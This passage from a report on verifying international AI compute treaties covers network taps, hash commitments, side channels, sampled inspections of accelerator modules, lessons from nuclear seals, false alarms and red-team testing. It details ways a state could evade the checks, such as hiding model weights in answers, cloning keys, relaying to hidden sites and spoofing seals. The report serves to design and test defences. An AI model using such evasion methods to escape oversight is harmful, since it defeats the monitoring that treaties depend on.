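2. The taps compute a hash of each group of messages and send only the hashes to the verifier. The owner keeps the messages.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching messages.
4. Computers in a sealed room on the owner's site check that the messages match the hashes, then repeat the declared computation on the recorded inputs.
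5. The verifier learns whether the results match, but never receives the messages themselves.

The hashes commit the owner to a record before anyone knows which parts the verifier will check. If the evader sent out a forbidden model disguised as answers to users, the permitted model would not reproduce those answers.

The design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya argues that this is essential, because arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and managed only extremely simple chips. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful that open designs, scans of sample chips and several processors voting on each result could make a module trustworthy. If they are right, modules and taps could complement each other.

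The taps belong to the verifier but handle the owner's secrets, so a passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the owner a copy of everything a tap sends out. The owner recomputes the hashes to check whether the tap sent anything else. Some message fields, such as random starting numbers, could also carry hidden information. The gateway overwrites these with numbers that the two sides generate together, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.

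Site A would need taps on a few fibres instead of modules on 10,000 accelerators. It would no longer matter which accelerator did a piece of work, so swapped modules and decoys inside the building would not help the evader. But the taps would not reveal accelerators moved to site B, so the verifier would still have to count the accelerators.

### What taps cost and what researchers have tested

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01 per cent to its total cost, and taps on the links between accelerators roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Applied only to the $300 million value of site A's accelerators, these percentages give under $30,000 for the outside links and $0.6 million to $4.5 million for the internal ones, though a site this small might pay a higher percentage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues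 expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Internal taps matter most for training, where accelerators exchange huge amounts of data. They are harder to build because accelerators in one rack often communicate over copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap. The alternatives need changes from the makers of switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Even on optical fibre, it is uncertain whether the split signal is strong enough at the highest speeds.

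Nobody has yet demonstrated the full gateway in hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single outside link typically carries 100 gigabits a second. An earlier device built from a network switch cleaned messages at that higher speed, but only one side had to trust it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related architecture but includes only a plan for a prototype.

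### Messages hidden in the answers

The permitted model's answers can carry hidden data. Repeating a computation on an accelerator can give slightly different results, so the check has to allow small deviations, and an evader can encode information in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) could get through. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

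Site A has a twentieth as many accelerators, so it could leak 2 megabits a second and send out the same model in about 46 days. This assumes the worst case, in which the evader controls every answer. Some developers have already published software that makes the computation exactly repeatable, which could reduce the leak.

Some hidden work needs almost no outgoing data. A forbidden model could spend a month on a weapons design problem and send out only a short answer. The design also doesn't limit what the owner can hide in data going into the cluster. Cankaya suggests occasionally filling all of the accelerators' memory with random data and testing whether they still hold it, which would erase a hidden model. This could take tens of minutes for a group of several hundred accelerators, and hours more if it included their storage drives.

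### Hidden wires and side channels

The taps are useless if data can leave another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) lists the possible routes. Optical fibre is thinner than a millimetre and fits inside almost any solid object. Researchers have sent 100 kilobits a second through 15 cm of concrete using radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, and 17 megabits a second through steel using ultrasound. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

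MIRI would accept leaks of a few kilobits a second, because a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to transmit at 5 kilobits a second. It proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with bends in the openings for air and cables. Power filters, radio jammers and sensors would weaken or detect signals that still get through, and inspectors would look for hidden transmitters.

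The materials would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. If site A used racks of 72 accelerators, it would need 18 groups, and the materials would cost $0.6 million to $2.7 million in total. This excludes the cost of guards. Taking ten racks apart for inspection could also destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The proposal came out of three weeks of research, and a prototype still has to be tested against determined attackers.

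The limit of a few kilobits helps little while the answers can carry far more. Site A's 2 megabits a second is 400 times MIRI's 5 kilobits, so a designer should make the computation repeatable before spending money on jammers and filters.

### Substituted taps

The evader could also replace a tap with one that leaves some messages out of the record. The replacement would need the genuine tap's signing key, so this is a cloning attack on a tap instead of a module. The hashes it does record would also have to match messages that the owner can produce later.

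Cankaya proposes several taps on each link, built by different suppliers, so that the evader would have to replace all of them at once. Inspectors would also make random checks that the taps came from the verifier.

A successful substitution would do far more damage than a hidden transmitter. A 100-gigabit link can carry a 1-terabyte model in 80 seconds, while the leak through site A's answers would take 46 days to carry the same model. But site A has only a few such links, so the verifier could afford a permanent camera or guard at each one.

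## Auditing an installed fleet

Remote checks can fail without anyone noticing, because a good enough attack produces the same signed messages as an untampered unit. A unit here means an accelerator, its module and the seal or casing around them. Inspectors who visit site A can examine the hardware itself, but they can't test all 10,000 units on every visit, so they test a random sample and calculate how much tampering a clean result rules out.

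### One inspection

Suppose the inspectors arrive without notice and ask the owner to leave all hardware where it is. The visit then has seven steps:

1. The inspectors draw units at random.
2. They read the serial numbers on the accelerator and the module, have each device sign a fresh random number, and check both keys against the registry of pairs and its record of replacements.
3. They examine the seal and the casing for signs of opening.
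4. They unplug the module while the accelerator is working and note how long the accelerator keeps running.
5. They reconnect the module and time its link to the accelerator with their own instrument.
6. They connect a genuine module from another pair, which the accelerator should refuse.
7. They compare the module's counter and chain of hashes, and the accelerator's own log, with the messages that the verifier has received.

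The inspectors should reveal the sample one rack at a time. If they handed over the whole list at the start, the owner's staff could repair the last units on it while the inspectors tested the first.

Serial numbers are easy to copy, so the signatures matter more. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) warn against treating inventory tools as security measures. They found radio tags easy to counterfeit or to move between objects undetected.

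The unplugging test takes a second with a continuous session, up to a minute with 60-second authorisations, and up to a day with 24-hour authorisations. An accelerator that keeps running past its limit has another source of authorisations, or firmware that no longer checks for them. If the module only reports, the accelerator will keep running, so the inspectors check instead that the verifier receives an alarm.

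An evader who knows the procedure could hide a device that authorises accelerator 4,217 but stops authorising it whenever someone unplugs the module, so that the accelerator stops as the inspectors expect. The inspectors should therefore send a few sampled units to a laboratory that can open them. At $30,000 an accelerator, destroying three per visit would cost $90,000.

If a team of two needs half an hour for each unit, a sample of 299 takes about 150 team-hours, or two working days for ten teams. Unplugging a module can halt a training run that uses thousands of accelerators, so the owner would probably prefer to pause each run once while the inspectors test all the sampled units in that run.

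### How many units to test

If the evader has tampered with a fraction f of the units, a randomly drawn unit is sound with probability 1 − f. The chance that n drawn units are all sound is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence, (1 − f)<sup>n</sup> must be no more than 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), rounded up. If the evader has moved 1,000 of site A's accelerators to site B and filled their slots with others, f is 10 per cent and the inspectors need to check 29 units. If it has moved only 100, f is 1 per cent and they need to check 299.

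The 95 per cent is the chance that the inspection would find tampering on that scale. It is not the probability that site A is clean, which also depends on how likely the state was to cheat.

The formula uses the tampered fraction, not the size of the fleet, so detecting the removal of 1,000 accelerators takes 299 tests in a fleet of 100,000 and 2,995 in a fleet of a million. A treaty therefore has to specify how many missing accelerators matter.

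The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins its nuclear sampling plans in the same way, by working out D, the smallest number of items an evader would have to tamper with to divert a given amount of material. For N items and an accepted chance β of missing every fault, the sample is N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>). With 100 faults among 10,000 units and β at 0.05, this gives 296, slightly below 299 because inspectors don't draw the same unit twice. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the formula as an approximation. The IAEA's "high" verification level has a target of a 90 per cent chance of detection, which would need 228 units here, and its lower levels have targets of 50 and 20 per cent.

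### Prediction, warning and missed faults

These numbers assume that the evader cannot predict the draw, has no warning, and leaves faults that an inspector will always see.

If the evader can predict which locations will be drawn for inspection, it will put sound units there beforehand. To prevent this, both sides can contribute to the random numbers used in the draw, so that neither controls the result.

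Advance notice of an inspection is as dangerous, because a lorry can cover the 800 km from site B in about half a day. With 24 hours' notice, the evader could have all 1,000 accelerators back in their racks. The IAEA carries out some inspections unannounced. At fuel fabrication plants it also makes random visits at short notice and compares what it finds with operating data that the plant has already submitted. To catch a state that borrows material from one site to show at another, it can inspect both at about the same time. Registered keys make it hard to count one accelerator twice, but they don't stop the owner from temporarily returning accelerators for an inspection.

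Inspectors also miss some faults. If they notice only half of the faults they come across, the effective fraction is f/2. The probability of detecting 1 per cent tampering with a sample of 299 then falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the sample has to double to bring it back to 95.

| Units tampered with at site A | Sample if inspectors see every fault | Sample if they see half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 59 |
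| 100 (1%) | 299 | 598 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Doubling the sample compensates for missed faults only if the misses are random, for example because tired inspectors overlook half the faults. If inspectors always notice a cut casing but never notice a copied key, an evader will copy keys, and no sample, however large, will detect the copies.

### What happened to nuclear seals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses nuclear monitoring as a precedent for monitoring chips. Under this draft treaty, inspectors would probably have to combine tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms in the chips and in-person visits. More than 23,000 seals are in place at nuclear facilities, according to its notes.

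The published tests of seals are discouraging. For *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 79 designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and learned to spoof every one with quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give results for 244 designs, 19 per cent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards:

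| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |

Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about a quarter of a second to the attack. In a separate test in 2006, 71 specialists in tamper detection did no better than chance when they tried to identify packages that a college student had tampered with using simple methods.

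These results are old, and the team was promoting its own alternative designs. The IAEA now uses some electronic seals that log every opening and protect the log cryptographically, and it assesses equipment for vulnerabilities before authorising it. But Johnston and colleagues found that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones, so electronics may not have solved the problem.

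Johnston and colleagues argue that ordinary seals are vulnerable because they must store the evidence of opening until an inspector comes, which gives an attacker time to erase it or fit a fresh copy. They propose storing a secret at installation that the seal destroys when someone opens it, so an attacker has nothing to erase and doesn't know what to put in a copy. A module that wipes its key on intrusion works the same way. The group's prototype seal, built from less than $8 of parts, showed the time of opening and a code for that minute, which only the inspectorate could predict. Requiring inspectors to report the code also prevents them from claiming checks they skipped.

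How people use a seal matters as much as its design. Johnston and Warner say that most attacks can be countered cheaply, but only if inspectors know the likely attacks and have had hands-on training. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the seal, how it is attached and the container, because someone could get in through a hole in the back of the casing and leave the seal intact.

Treaty inspectors may not be allowed to touch the equipment, so the owner's technician could hide the real module in one hand and unplug another one. Johnston and colleagues suggest protocols such as "keep the used parts", in which the inspectors take the removed seal with them. For modules, the treaty should give inspectors the right to handle the hardware themselves.

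An inspector could also be working for the evader. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its staff. A chip inspectorate could reduce this risk by pairing inspectors from rival states.

### False alarms

Between visits, the verifier depends on alarms such as missed messages, slow answers and tripped sensors. If each module raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, site A's 10,000 modules produce 10 false alarms a day. The IAEA generally sets a low false-alarm probability for its statistical tests, such as 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, testing every module daily would produce 100 false alarms a day.

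Visiting the site for every alarm is impractical, but accepting the owner's explanations lets an evader hide tampering among false alarms. Tampering with 1,000 units over a year, with one alarm each, would raise the daily average only from 10 alarms to 12.7. Over a month, that is about 380 alarms instead of 300, a difference the verifier would notice if it knew the false alarm rate. To measure that rate without relying on the owner, the verifier could run 1,000 modules in its own lab for 30 days and expect about 30 false alarms, although heat and vibration at site A might produce a different number.

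Random checks help here too. In that year, 1,000 of the 4,650 alarms would be real. Inspectors who thoroughly investigated 13 alarms, chosen at random, would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them, as long as the evidence survived until they came. The verifier could handle each alarm as follows:

1. It immediately sends a new challenge and has the module time the link. If the answer is correct and the counter and chain are unbroken, it records a brief fault.
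2. Otherwise the accelerator stays off, and the owner leaves the unit untouched in view of a camera.
3. A random draw decides whether inspectors come to the site or the owner ships the sealed unit to them.
4. The verifier approves a return to service, or a replacement, only after it has seen the accelerator and checked its key.

When a seal is broken or a camera fails, the IAEA doesn't assume that anyone has removed material, but it settles the question by checking the material itself. By the same rule, an owner's report of a power cut would not be enough, and inspectors would need to check the hardware. Since an attacker may need only minutes to copy a key, the random draw for inspection should also include some brief faults.

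The verifier could instead count an alarm only when two sensors trip. If the sensors fail independently, false alarms fall from 10 a day to one in 100 days. But an evader then has to fool only one sensor. If each sensor catches 90 per cent of attacks, both trip on only 81 per cent.

Inspections also produce false alarms. If a sound unit fails the seven steps once in 1,000 times, a sample of 299 has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. A single failure should therefore lead to a larger follow-up sample, as it does at the IAEA, before anyone accuses a state of cheating.

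### Attacks and defences

| Attack | Main defences | What an inspection adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Per-pair keys, rate limits, continuous sessions | Wrong-module test | Hidden accelerators registered as replacements |
| Relay to site B | Timing the link | Timing with the inspectors' own instrument | Accelerators hidden within about 750 m |
| Moving module and accelerator together | Network delay from landmarks | Count of units and keys | Moves too short for the landmarks to detect |
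| Cloning | Tamper-responsive keys, high cost per key, hash chains | Comparison of counters and logs | A copy that never contacts the verifier, with a convincing original at site A |
| Interposer or decoy | Interlock, enclosure, site-wide power meter | Examination of seals and cables, laboratory samples | An enclosure that a state can open unnoticed |
| Undeclared site | Authorisation built into every chip | Nothing | Every accelerator that runs without authorisation |

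### A site that nobody declared

Sampling covers only the units on the list. If the 1,000 accelerators at site B can run without authorisation, as today's chips can, inspectors could test all 10,000 units at site A, find nothing wrong and learn nothing about site B.

Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task. Verifiers must account for the use of known data centres, and also establish that nobody has hidden ones. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

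- security features inside the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Nobody will install taps or meters at site B, so only the verification layers that depend on people remain. Baker and colleagues add satellite images as a weaker supplement, but site B is probably too small for the images to reveal it.

The sampling formula also gives a rough estimate of how much whistleblowers could help. If 30 people know about site B and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 45 per cent. After three years it is 84 per cent. But a state would choose loyal people and watch them. If that cut each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the first-year figure would be 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues point out the same weakness, and add that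 interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie and that third parties may struggle to verify intelligence findings.

Production records could show how many accelerators exist before any disappear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, and proposes inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews. If the records showed 11,000 chips delivered to a state that had declared only 10,000, inspectors would know to look for another 1,000, but not where. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that smugglers could divert chips before anyone seals them, and that developers could rent computing in another country.

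Small sites may matter more than they appear to. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites like site B could then do the work of one large cluster. They still conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. The experts behind the UN brief gave estimates ranging from two years to "total impossibility" for hardware that rival states could rely on.

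Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the evader, together they have an 87.5 per cent chance. Two sensors on the same decoy accelerator count as one layer, but a technician who knows about the decoy adds a second.

### What a red-team test should include

In a red-team test, specialists attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. Baker and colleagues list such tests of verification proposals among the work still to do. For a module, the test should meet at least these conditions:

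- The attackers hold working modules and accelerators for months, with the full design, a laboratory and a budget similar to a state's.
- They try every attack in the table, including a relay from the next building, and also attack the clock, the counters, the registry and the inspectors' own instruments.
- They look for weak points in manufacture, shipping, storage, installation, repair and disposal.
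- They report the cost of the first success and of each further unit separately.
- They repeat the work after every significant change to the hardware or firmware.

The test should also cover the inspectors. The attackers tamper with some units and leave others alone, and trained inspectors try to tell them apart at normal working speed. If the inspectors catch all of 59 tampered units, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 95 per cent of units tampered with in the same way. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent per module per day, the verifier needs about 3,000 module-days without a false alarm, such as 100 modules running for 30 days.

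Johnston and colleagues think the value of such a test depends on who the attackers are. They recommend hackers, tinkerers, loophole finders and critics of the organisation, and say the organisation must not deny the findings or retaliate against those who report them. Under a treaty, each side should appoint its own team, because neither will trust a clean result from the other's team. The parties should also agree in advance what counts as a failure, since a state that has already installed thousands of modules will be tempted to explain a failure away.
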